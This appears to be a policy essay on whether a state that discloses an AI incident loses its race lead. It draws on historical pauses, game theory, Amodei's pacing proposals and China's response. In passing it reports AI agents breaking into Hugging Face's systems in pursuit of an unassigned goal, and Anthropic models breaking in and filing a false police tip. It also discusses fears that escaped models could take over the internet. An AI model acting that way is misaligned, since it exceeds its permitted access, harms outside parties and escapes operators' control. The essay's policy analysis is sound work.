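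The pause was narrower than the "ban" some headlines reported. It began on October 17, 2014, and covered new federal money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air among mammals. Laboratories could still test natural strains. The government only encouraged scientists who already had grants, or whose money came from elsewhere, to stop, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project as urgently necessary for public health or national security. The people running an AI program would presumably request the national security exemption as soon as a similar pause began.

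Officials expected the funding pause to last less than a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy. It lasted 38 months, until December 19, 2017, when NIH issued its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The government had promised to lift the pause when it adopted a new policy, but had not set a date. The advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and did not finish its recommendations until June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. When the pause ended, officials still had not decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies they had put on hold at the start, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

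Some researchers did other work in the meantime, while others lost time. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose laboratory in Wisconsin had produced one of the disputed papers, told CIDRAP that his team had spent the period using a system without live virus to identify mutations that help bird flu adapt to mammals. The team could now propose testing what those mutations did to the virus itself. The virologist Paul Duprex said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that a great deal of time had been spent justifying it.

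The pause applied to American funding, so foreign laboratories with their own money could carry on, and some related work abroad continued even with American funding. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is about a grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth, whose partners included the Wuhan Institute of Virology. About two years into the pause, NIH staff ruled that the grant's coronavirus experiments fell outside the restriction, relying largely on EcoHealth's own assurances. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with a strong view of this research, and a single grant is not enough to show whether foreign scientists overtook American ones.

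No government was trying to win a race in gain-of-function research either, so the case is weak evidence about rivals. It is much better evidence that a government can impose a long pause on itself after its own accidents. But the US government had little to lose in that field, and in 2026 it refused to do the same for AI, where it believed it had a national lead to protect.

### Castle Bravo and the test moratorium

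On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The blast equaled 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls and on 28 American servicemen. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was outside the danger zone Washington had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

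Washington admitted only part of this. On March 11 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the test had unexpectedly exposed islanders and servicemen to radiation, and said they were all well. Three days later the Lucky Dragon reached its home port, and a Japanese newspaper soon reported the story. The accident therefore came out through the press as much as through official disclosure, and some of the anger that followed was surely about the evasions as well as the bomb.

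Pressure for a test ban came quickly. In early April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. By the following year, a petition against nuclear weapons had gathered about 30 million signatures in Japan. The United States paid Japan two million dollars in compensation but kept testing. It exploded the next bomb in the same series before the end of March and four more by the middle of May.

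The Soviet Union and Britain carried on as well. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb, the same basic type as Bravo, in November 1955. The accident is hard to blame for this Soviet advance, since the Americans had lost no testing time to it.

The halt came on October 31, 1958, four years and eight months after Bravo. The Soviet Union had announced its own suspension that March, just after finishing a large series of tests. The Americans and British declined to follow at once and spent the summer testing. All three then agreed to stop while they negotiated in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and then none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for 34 months.

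Fear of fallout helped bring this about, but it was not the only cause. President Eisenhower's science advisers had concluded that a mutual halt to testing would favor the United States, because it had more advanced weapons and a freeze would preserve its lead. The American government gave in to the pressure over fallout only when it could do so while keeping that lead.

The end of the moratorium is less encouraging. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the most powerful ever exploded. It had prepared in secret while the talks continued. The United States answered with small underground tests within two weeks but was not ready for a major atmospheric series until the following April. Matching restraint had protected both sides for nearly three years, but the Soviet Union then gained an advantage of several months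 because it had prepared to break the moratorium.

Neither side lost its deterrent as a result. By 1961 each had enough hydrogen bombs to destroy much of the other, and another round of tests could not change that. States may be more willing to stop when they already have enough of what they are racing for.

### Omicron

South Africa's case involved no race and no pause. The country admitted something alarming, and other governments punished it within a day.

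On November 25, 2021, South Africa's health minister and a team of scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus, which the World Health Organization (WHO) soon named Omicron. The scientists had also posted its genetic sequence to an international database. Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues (2022) write in *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* that the travel bans that followed came too late to keep the variant out, because it was already present in other countries. They had a stake in how the world responded, since one of them, Tulio de Oliveira, led the team that identified Omicron.

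Britain imposed the first travel ban, and many other countries followed. Britain lifted its ban on December 15. The American ban, which covered eight southern African countries, ended on December 31, CBS News reported. The bans lasted only a few weeks, but they fell just before the summer holidays, South Africa's best season for tourism. The industry lost more than a billion rand (about 55 million euros) in bookings over the first weekend, according to Travel News' *Inbound tourism's loss is over R1bn*. The figure comes from a quick survey of about 600 businesses, which had an obvious interest in having the bans lifted. The survey also projected a loss of 78 percent of expected business through March if the bans stayed.

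Customers were slow to return after the bans ended. Suppliers told Travel News that very few bookings came back. Tourism Update's *December's tourism numbers hit by Omicron* reported that international arrivals in December were 33 percent lower than in November, though overall foreign traveler numbers were still 24 percent higher than a year before.

The damage is much harder to find in the national accounts. South Africa's economy grew by 1.2 percent in the last quarter of 2021 after shrinking by 1.7 percent in the previous quarter, though travel bans and fuel prices held growth back, according to SowetanLIVE's *SA’s economy grew at fastest pace in 14 years in 2021* (2022). *The South African economy records a positive fourth quarter*, from the national statistics agency Stats SA, even lists tourist accommodation among the businesses that helped trade grow as the country's own lockdown eased.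 So the penalty was severe for hotels and tour operators but small for the state. Even so, a minister deciding whether to announce the next variant would hear more from the hotels than from the statisticians.

Scientists suffered too. Moodley and colleagues report that some received death threats, and that a laboratory in California could not ship its partners in Cape Town the reagents they needed to study the variant. The bans therefore slowed research on the variant that had prompted them.

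South Africa had already faced travel bans after its scientists identified the Beta variant in October 2020. Some of those bans were still in force a year later, long after other variants had replaced Beta. The country still reported Omicron, and its scientists had good reasons to, since vaccine makers began work on an updated vaccine as soon as they had the sequence. But the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that the system "disincentivises countries from alerting others", as the South China Morning Post's *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre* reported.

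### Do penalties make governments report less?

Researchers have tested that warning on much larger samples, and the evidence mostly supports it. In theory, though, the effect could go either way. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Reporting it may bring medical help but will probably bring trade sanctions, which the government can avoid by keeping quiet at the risk of a wider epidemic. They found that not all sanctions discourage reporting.

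Meningitis in Africa provides the best test, because within a decade governments there faced first a penalty for reporting the disease and then a reward. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at a price many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. From 1996, a group formed by the WHO supplied subsidized vaccine to countries that reported enough cases.

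*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi requirement, the share of countries reporting fell by 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend, which would add up to about a third of the countries over the seven years from 1989 to 1995. Once the vaccine was on offer, the share rose by about 6 points a year.

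Something else, such as better or worse health services, might have changed reporting in general, so the researchers used measles, which neither policy affected, as a comparison. This reduced the estimated effect of the penalty to 3.4 points a year, which was only weakly significant, and left that of the reward at 6.6 points, which was clearly significant. The evidence here is therefore stronger for rewards than for penalties. Some of the rise may also be due to a standard method for reporting meningitis, which the WHO introduced at about the same time as the vaccine. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause.

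Reporting dropped sharply outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics, and much less inside it. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly claimed to have no cases. Governments seem to have kept quiet where they could expect others to believe them. Most AI incidents happen on a developer's own computers, so a denial is easier to believe than it would be for an epidemic.

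Two broader studies point the same way. *Concealing Disease* examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that unwillingness to report, as well as poor surveillance, caused delays. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* found qualified support for a link, since the gap was associated with a country's civil liberties and level of development. It used only one year of development data, so it cannot separate secrecy from weak institutions very well.

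Lower-level officials also hold back reports. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named political and economic obstacles to passing reports upward, as well as shortages of staff and laboratories. An AI developer can similarly delay its government's reports by holding back its own.

Before 2005, the WHO could not announce an outbreak unless the country concerned confirmed it. A reform adopted that year, and in force from 2007, let it publish on other evidence. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) counts the WHO's outbreak reports for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge predicted that the reform would matter most for countries politically distant from the United States, as measured by UN votes, because they could expect tough border restrictions and little help if they reported an outbreak.

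Reports from countries farther from Washington increased relative to those from countries closer to it. Each extra point of distance on the voting scale went with a rise of about 8 percent in the simplest version of the analysis and about 38 percent in the version with the most controls. These are percentages of the number of reports plus one, a common adjustment when many countries have none. The direction is consistent, but the size depends a good deal on the method. There was no similar rise with distance from China or Russia.

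A state in an AI race resembles Ge's isolated countries, at least in relation to its rival, because it can expect suspicion and little help if it reports an incident. According to Ge, such a state becomes more forthcoming when it believes the news will come out anyway. No international body can yet fill the WHO's role for AI. Even in nuclear power, where accidents are far easier to detect, states agreed to a convention on early notification only after Chernobyl.

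### How much of this carries over to AI?

The table compares the earlier halts with OpenAI's in 2026. The most important differences are how quickly a lead shrinks while work is stopped and whether outsiders can see that it has stopped.

| What stopped | For how long | Did others stop? | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Apollo flights | 20 months | The Soviet Union, for 18 months, after its own accident | Launches |
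| New US funding for some gain-of-function research | 38 months | Other researchers, if they chose to | The funding rules, but little of the laboratory work |
| Nuclear tests | 34 months | Yes: the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | Most explosions, but not preparations |
| Travel from southern Africa | Under three weeks (Britain), about a month (US) | No race | The bans |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's best models | About three weeks in two halts | Anthropic paused some training for reasons of its own | What the company announced |

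A state with a six-month lead in AI that halted for 20 months, as Apollo did, would end up 14 months behind if its rival kept up its pace. A three-week halt would take away only about an eighth of its lead. Officials who cite Apollo to show that a great power can admit a disaster without losing the race should add that the United States could halt that long and still win because rockets took years to build on both sides.

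But software is also faster to repair. NASA had to rebuild a spacecraft and prove it in flight, whereas OpenAI could rebuild much of its training system in weeks. If a halt lasts only as long as the repair, fast technology shortens both the halt and the lead, and the state may lose only a fairly small fraction of its lead.

This reasoning fails for a halt that waits on a political decision. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three times as long as officials had planned because it depended on advisers, conferences and a new policy. None of these would have moved faster if the pause had covered AI models instead of viruses. A government that fears for its lead therefore has more reason to fear an open-ended review than a shutdown for repairs. Setting an end date in advance could reduce that danger, but the pause might then end before anyone had dealt with the risk. When the gain-of-function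 pause ended, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the new review system working first.

The AI race also has no fixed end. The Soviet Union could no longer win the race to the Moon once Americans had walked on it. In AI, a state that keeps its position through one halt has to defend it again a few months later, and another incident could force another halt.

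Outsiders can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground and can scatter radioactive debris across borders, and a crewed rocket launch is hard to miss. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. News of OpenAI's October restart and Anthropic's training pause came out late, so a rival could not have planned around either halt. This lack of visible signs gives a state some protection when it has to halt training.

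It makes matching much harder, though. The nuclear powers stopped testing together in 1958 partly because each expected to notice if the others cheated. Even so, experts meeting in Geneva that summer proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect tests, mostly because small underground explosions were easy to confuse with earthquakes. AI training is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, and is more like the secret Soviet preparations for the 1961 tests than the tests themselves. Watching a data center's electricity supply might not help much, since OpenAI moved most of the idle computing power to other models during its August restrictions, and the building would have looked as busy as ever from outside.

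## Would a rival keep going if one state slowed down?

A state that slows down after admitting an incident loses ground only if its rival keeps working. The rival might slow down too, since it may fear the same technology and may be racing mainly because it expects the other side to race. Officials often assume the rival would keep going.

### The fear as a two-state game

Suppose two states are building advanced AI, and each must decide whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will choose. If both slow down, each scores 4, because the technology gets safer and neither falls behind. If both race, each scores 2. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the other scores 3. The scores are only an illustration, but they capture the fear fairly well, since a state does best when both slow down and worst when it slows down alone.

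If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down earns 4p on average and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A government could want a joint slowdown, think there was a 60 percent chance that its rival would go along, and still do better on average by racing (2.6 against 2.4).

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each state would prefer to slow down if it were sure enough that the other would too.

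Racing alone might score 5 instead of 3 if both governments believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate the other for good. Racing would then earn 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Slowing would earn as much only if p were 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each government therefore does better by racing, even if it is certain its rival will slow down. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had slowed down.

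If one government publicly slows down, its rival has reason to do the same only in the assurance game. There, a rival that has seen the slowdown scores 4 by matching it and 3 by carrying on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival does better by carrying on, which scores 5. In either game, the rival has to believe the slowdown is real, which is hard when outsiders cannot see whether a developer has stopped training.

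Restraint is easier to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma when the states face it repeatedly. Suppose they choose again every month, and each will slow down until the other cheats, then race from then on. A state that keeps slowing gets 4 a month, while one that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 a month. If w is the chance that the contest will still be open next month, slowing down is at least as good as cheating when 4/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + 2w/(1 − w), or w ≥ 1/3. A government that thinks one month's head start could settle the contest would put w near zero, below even this seemingly low threshold. The calculation also assumes that each side notices cheating at once.

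*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle game-theory dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right for the United States and China, whichever state reports an incident has a better chance of persuading the other to fix its test environments than to stop training. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, which would make racing alone worth much less than 5 in the game. But whether the rival also slows down depends on what its leaders believe racing alone is worth.

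People seem to respond to what a competitor does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had done before. A leading state's restraint may therefore encourage restraint from its rival. But participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and the leading state's rival is behind. The participants were also playing a simple game and had no ministries or armies to answer to, so states may behave differently.

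A two-player race is also a simplification. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had little chance of threatening the leaders, but a government that wants an excuse to keep racing can always point to another competitor.

### How news of an incident could change the game

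An incident report may change what the rival believes about the payoffs. The table lists the two games above, then three ways a frightening report might alter them if both states believe it.

| What the states believe | Both slow | Both race | Slow alone | Race alone | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone brings a modest advantage | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Racing alone brings dominance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | No chance is high enough |
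| All advanced systems share a danger | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1/2 |
| The danger also crosses borders | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Racing together is worse than being left behind | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 | None |

Suppose the states begin in the prisoner's dilemma, and a report convinces both that any sufficiently advanced system may escape its operators. The payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3, because dominance is worth less if the winner may lose control of the system that won it. The payoff from racing together falls from 2 to 1, because both states now run that risk. Slowing down becomes worthwhile once the chance that the rival will also slow down reaches one half.

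The gain shrinks if an accident in one country can hurt the other. A state that slows down alone would then fall behind and still be exposed to its rival's escaped models, and the required chance goes back up to two thirds. In the last row, the most frightening case, each state does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Employees who want to stop training may already see things this way. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

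If the incident looks like one developer's carelessness, the rival has no reason to change its mind. It may think its own engineers would never have left the connection open. It may even race harder, expecting the other state to spend the next few months on repairs and hearings.

A government can most easily calm its public after an AI incident by blaming one company or contractor and saying that the rest of its program is sound. But that explanation gives a foreign rival the least reason to slow down. A government that hopes its rival will slow down too has to say that the problem may exist in every AI program, which invites more pressure on its own.

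Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure in July is the best evidence that reporting an incident can lead a rival to slow down. Anthropic searched its own records for the same fault and stopped some of its work. A rival government could order its developers to search their records too, but it could also keep the results secret and let the work continue.

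### What theory predicts about risky races

The two-state game leaves out how states learn to handle a technology as they go. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, includes this learning in its model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as a mix of a nuclear arms race, in which power comes with a risk of catastrophe, and a patent race, in which progress is uncertain and coming first matters.

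Two states compete to be the first to use a dangerous technology successfully. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. Knowledge grows by chance from round to round, so the state that is behind may catch up. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology with no risk of disaster.

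The winner scores 0, and the loser scores −e, where e stands for the enmity between the two states and lies between 0 and 1. Each state scores −1 in a disaster, so a disaster is always worse than losing. The model therefore covers leaders who would risk a disaster to avoid losing, but not leaders who would rather suffer one than see their rival win. Each state can also see how much the other knows. A state that waits does not use the technology, but its knowledge keeps growing, so it is more like a developer that holds back a release than one that stops training.

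According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or that is far behind, holds off using a risky technology until it catches up. A trailing state that is very hostile and close behind cuts corners to gamble for the advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a footrace. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat and risk being caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may think that a shortcut is the only way to win.

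If the leading state slowed down and let a hostile rival draw level, it would lose its lead, but a disaster could become less likely. In the model, the trailing state is most reckless when it is both a bitter enemy and a close competitor, which is how some officials describe China. If the rival is less hostile or weaker, the model predicts that letting it catch up adds to the danger.

The model also shows how safety knowledge can lead to more racing. In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster each time, both states always use it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state can wait. Above 20 percent, both can wait, and neither uses its most powerful version until one of them masters the technology, even if the trailing state draws level.

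Now suppose engineers cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent. Each use is safer, but both states switch from caution to using the most powerful version every time, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They focus on the safest outcome that rational states could reach in each situation, so real states that coordinate badly could do worse.

Beyond a certain point, making the technology safer reduces the overall risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity between rivals is high. Bitter enemies would cut corners anyway, so safer technology changes their behavior less.

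The model assumes that both states already know the risks, but extending it suggests that the warning and the fix in an incident report may have opposite effects. A warning that advanced systems are riskier than anyone thought could raise a rival's estimate of the risk from 16 percent to 21 percent and persuade it to wait, while a fix could lower the estimate again and persuade it to go ahead. This is only a weak reason for the United States and China to share warnings and withhold fixes if their enmity is high, and a fix also protects people whether or not it changes anyone's strategy.

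A leading state could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither very small nor very large. An incident report given freely would not secure restraint in this way, but a regular exchange might if each side expected to lose access by cheating.

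### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing AI progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

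The evaluators matter most to a rival's decision, because a rival that could confirm a slowdown would have less reason to fear being the only one to stop. But inspectors whom American companies trust would not automatically reassure Beijing, and Amodei acknowledged that governments would find it hard to check each other's compliance. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead.

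The second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on November 30 and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the frontier as a whole advances. VandeHei and Allen reported that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

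This kind of wait is narrower than a pause. During those 60 to 90 days, a company could presumably still sell the new model and use older ones for research. But it couldn't use its best model to help build the next one, which may be a large loss if AI now drives much of the progress.

Both essays treat China as a partner and as the reason not to stop. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He welcomed the incident channel and wanted more coordination with China, but he also wanted to keep export controls on American technology. The controls can slow China without its consent, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down too. But they also make China less willing to slow down voluntarily, as any agreement would require.

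### Support and objections at home

The four biggest American AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Dario Amodei of Anthropic that day. On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

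In these endorsements, each company says it would slow down if the others did, as one would expect in an assurance game. The endorsements are weaker evidence than they appear, because a company gives up nothing by praising a joint slowdown until somebody arranges one. An actual slowdown could be expensive for the whole country. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure may reach 2.5 percent of US economic output next year, so a commercial setback for these companies would probably hurt the wider economy.

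In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One answer is that, in the game, a company that slows down alone may score 0, while a law that binds every company could give each of them 4. Sacks still had a point, since a company that believed its own warnings could act alone, as Anthropic later did.

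In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to suit themselves. He argued that big developers with a single family of models could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many firms that build small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's objection is about competition between American companies. A law that exempted small developers would address much of his objection, but it would not settle whether China would take advantage of an American slowdown.

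Others did make the argument about China. The fear of slowing first is plain in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic.

The US government's response was modest. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen reported that by early December, more than eleven weeks after his first essay, there was no new law. The president called fears of extinction a "hoax". A Chinese official looking for proof that Washington would slow down would have found only executives' speeches and the voluntary accord.

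### China's answer

Beijing rejected the September proposal but not the concern behind it. Its foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su described AI as central to China's sovereignty and said Beijing would not jeopardize it after years of narrowing the gap.

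The proposal's wording gave China reasons for suspicion. Amodei wanted to keep the "AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", and some analysts already saw export controls on chips as a slowdown that the United States had forced on China. Anthropic had also published a policy paper whose better scenario for 2028 gave democracies a commanding lead, with tighter limits on Chinese laboratories' access to computing power. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China could hardly be expected to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

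The rival's position in the race matters as well as tone. The two-state game gives both sides 4 for slowing together, but a joint slowdown that freezes the gap is worth less to the state that is behind. Suppose China gets only 2.5 from it, because it would be agreeing to stay second. That is less than the 3 it could get by racing alone, so China does better by racing whatever the United States does, even while the United States still sees an assurance game. American officials might then sincerely offer to slow down and be baffled when China refuses. A state that is behind can still accept such an offer, as Moscow did when it joined the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, even though the moratorium favored the American lead.

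Chinese state media interpreted American overtures in much this way. In July the Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, wrote that Washington was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible, according to Asia Times (2026). The columnist Chen Xia predicted that the September talks would yield only "toothless risk management clauses" and accused the United States of seeking rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. If the United States reported a frightening incident and then asked China to slow down, readers of such commentary might suspect a trick.

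*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss pacing at those talks. The governments agreed on the incident channel, which lets them exchange warnings but does not require either to slow down.

In the same week that Western newspapers were reporting China's rejection of pacing, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. It covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and AI that improves itself, which are very close to Amodei's concerns. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, told reporters that there was "more common ground than people might assume". This overlap suggests that Chinese officials think at least some of the danger is common to all advanced systems, the belief that makes a rival more likely to match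 a slowdown.

A safety framework falls far short of a slowdown, however. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes AI use one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said neither government seemed ready for a real loss of control.

Several Chinese scholars want more cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommends emergency contact points between the two governments, a joint technical group and shared methods for testing models. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she warned that a rival could mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate. This risk gives a state a reason to report an incident even if nobody slows down. She also pointed out that an open model from the Chinese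 company Z.ai had helped contain the agents at Hugging Face.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges about incidents, provided they are reciprocal. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes an article in which Cai wrote that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Xie speaks for the government, while scholars such as Cai help shape the debate in China but do not set policy.

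These scholars favor discussing incidents, agreeing on tests and setting a few red lines. This is much weaker than a promise that China would stop training if an American model escaped. An American government could reasonably expect a serious reply to a notification, and perhaps a quiet check of Chinese systems, without expecting a matching pause.

### What developers did

Companies have done more to slow down than either government has, though less than they have proposed. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

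Amodei wants the law to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. Part of the difference may be caution about a new procedure, but the difference is also a rough measure of how much longer a developer is willing to wait when its competitors must wait too. A government that fears slowing alone would probably do the same, accepting a short halt for its own reasons but asking for an agreement before a longer one.

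Anthropic's delay may offer the first clear test of whether AI developers will match a competitor's slowdown, because the company announced it in advance and did not present it as a fix for a particular fault. In early December it was too soon to know whether OpenAI or Google would also slow down or use the weeks to get ahead. Even if they do slow down, that would be limited evidence of how a rival state would respond, because they are American companies under the same government as Anthropic and their leaders had already said publicly that they wanted to slow down. No Chinese developer was among the companies that endorsed pacing in September. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible release, but those statements do not commit their companies to slowing down.

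## Does hiding an incident protect the lead?

A hidden incident may still come out, perhaps at a worse moment and after months of official silence. Officials who fear disclosure tend to overlook this risk and assume the secret will hold. A race does make concealment easier in one respect, because a state with a six-month lead needs to hide an incident only until it has finished its next model or two, rather than for decades.

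### How secrets get out

People outside the program may notice the damage, staff may talk, or a foreign intelligence service may find out. The fault may also cause a second incident, because the people who could have fixed it never heard about the first.

| Route | Incident confined to a laboratory | Incident that reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Victims notice | Nobody outside to notice | Likely if the damage is visible |
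| Staff talk | The main risk | A risk, but victims may speak first |
| Foreign intelligence finds out | Needs a spy or a hacked network | Easier, with traces on other people's machines |
| The fault recurs | Possible in any similar model | Possible, and outsiders may connect the two events |

An incident that affects outside systems leaves evidence with people the government does not control. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. But victims can easily miss what happened. Anthropic found its models' break-ins and the false police tip in its own records.

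Victims may also notice a break-in without knowing who was behind it. A ministry whose model had broken into a foreign company's computers could say nothing while the company blamed criminals. But if the company's government decided that the ministry's country had attacked deliberately, the ministry would have to admit the accident or let the accusation stand.

A laboratory incident has no outside victims, so the secret depends mostly on staff. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any month. If 20 people know, the secret has about an 89 percent chance of lasting six months. If 200 know, the chance falls to about 30 percent. (The figures are invented, and real people influence one another, but the number who know clearly matters.)

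A government can keep an incident secret by telling very few people, but then engineers elsewhere in the program cannot check their own systems for the same fault. Early warnings at OpenAI went unheeded before the Hugging Face break-in, even though nobody there was trying to hide the problem from colleagues. Deliberately restricting the news would make this kind of failure more likely.

A state that hides an AI incident from a rival also keeps its own companies from learning from it. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued that companies could find root causes if they saw several incidents together. She also said that the US government typically learns of AI failures from the media.

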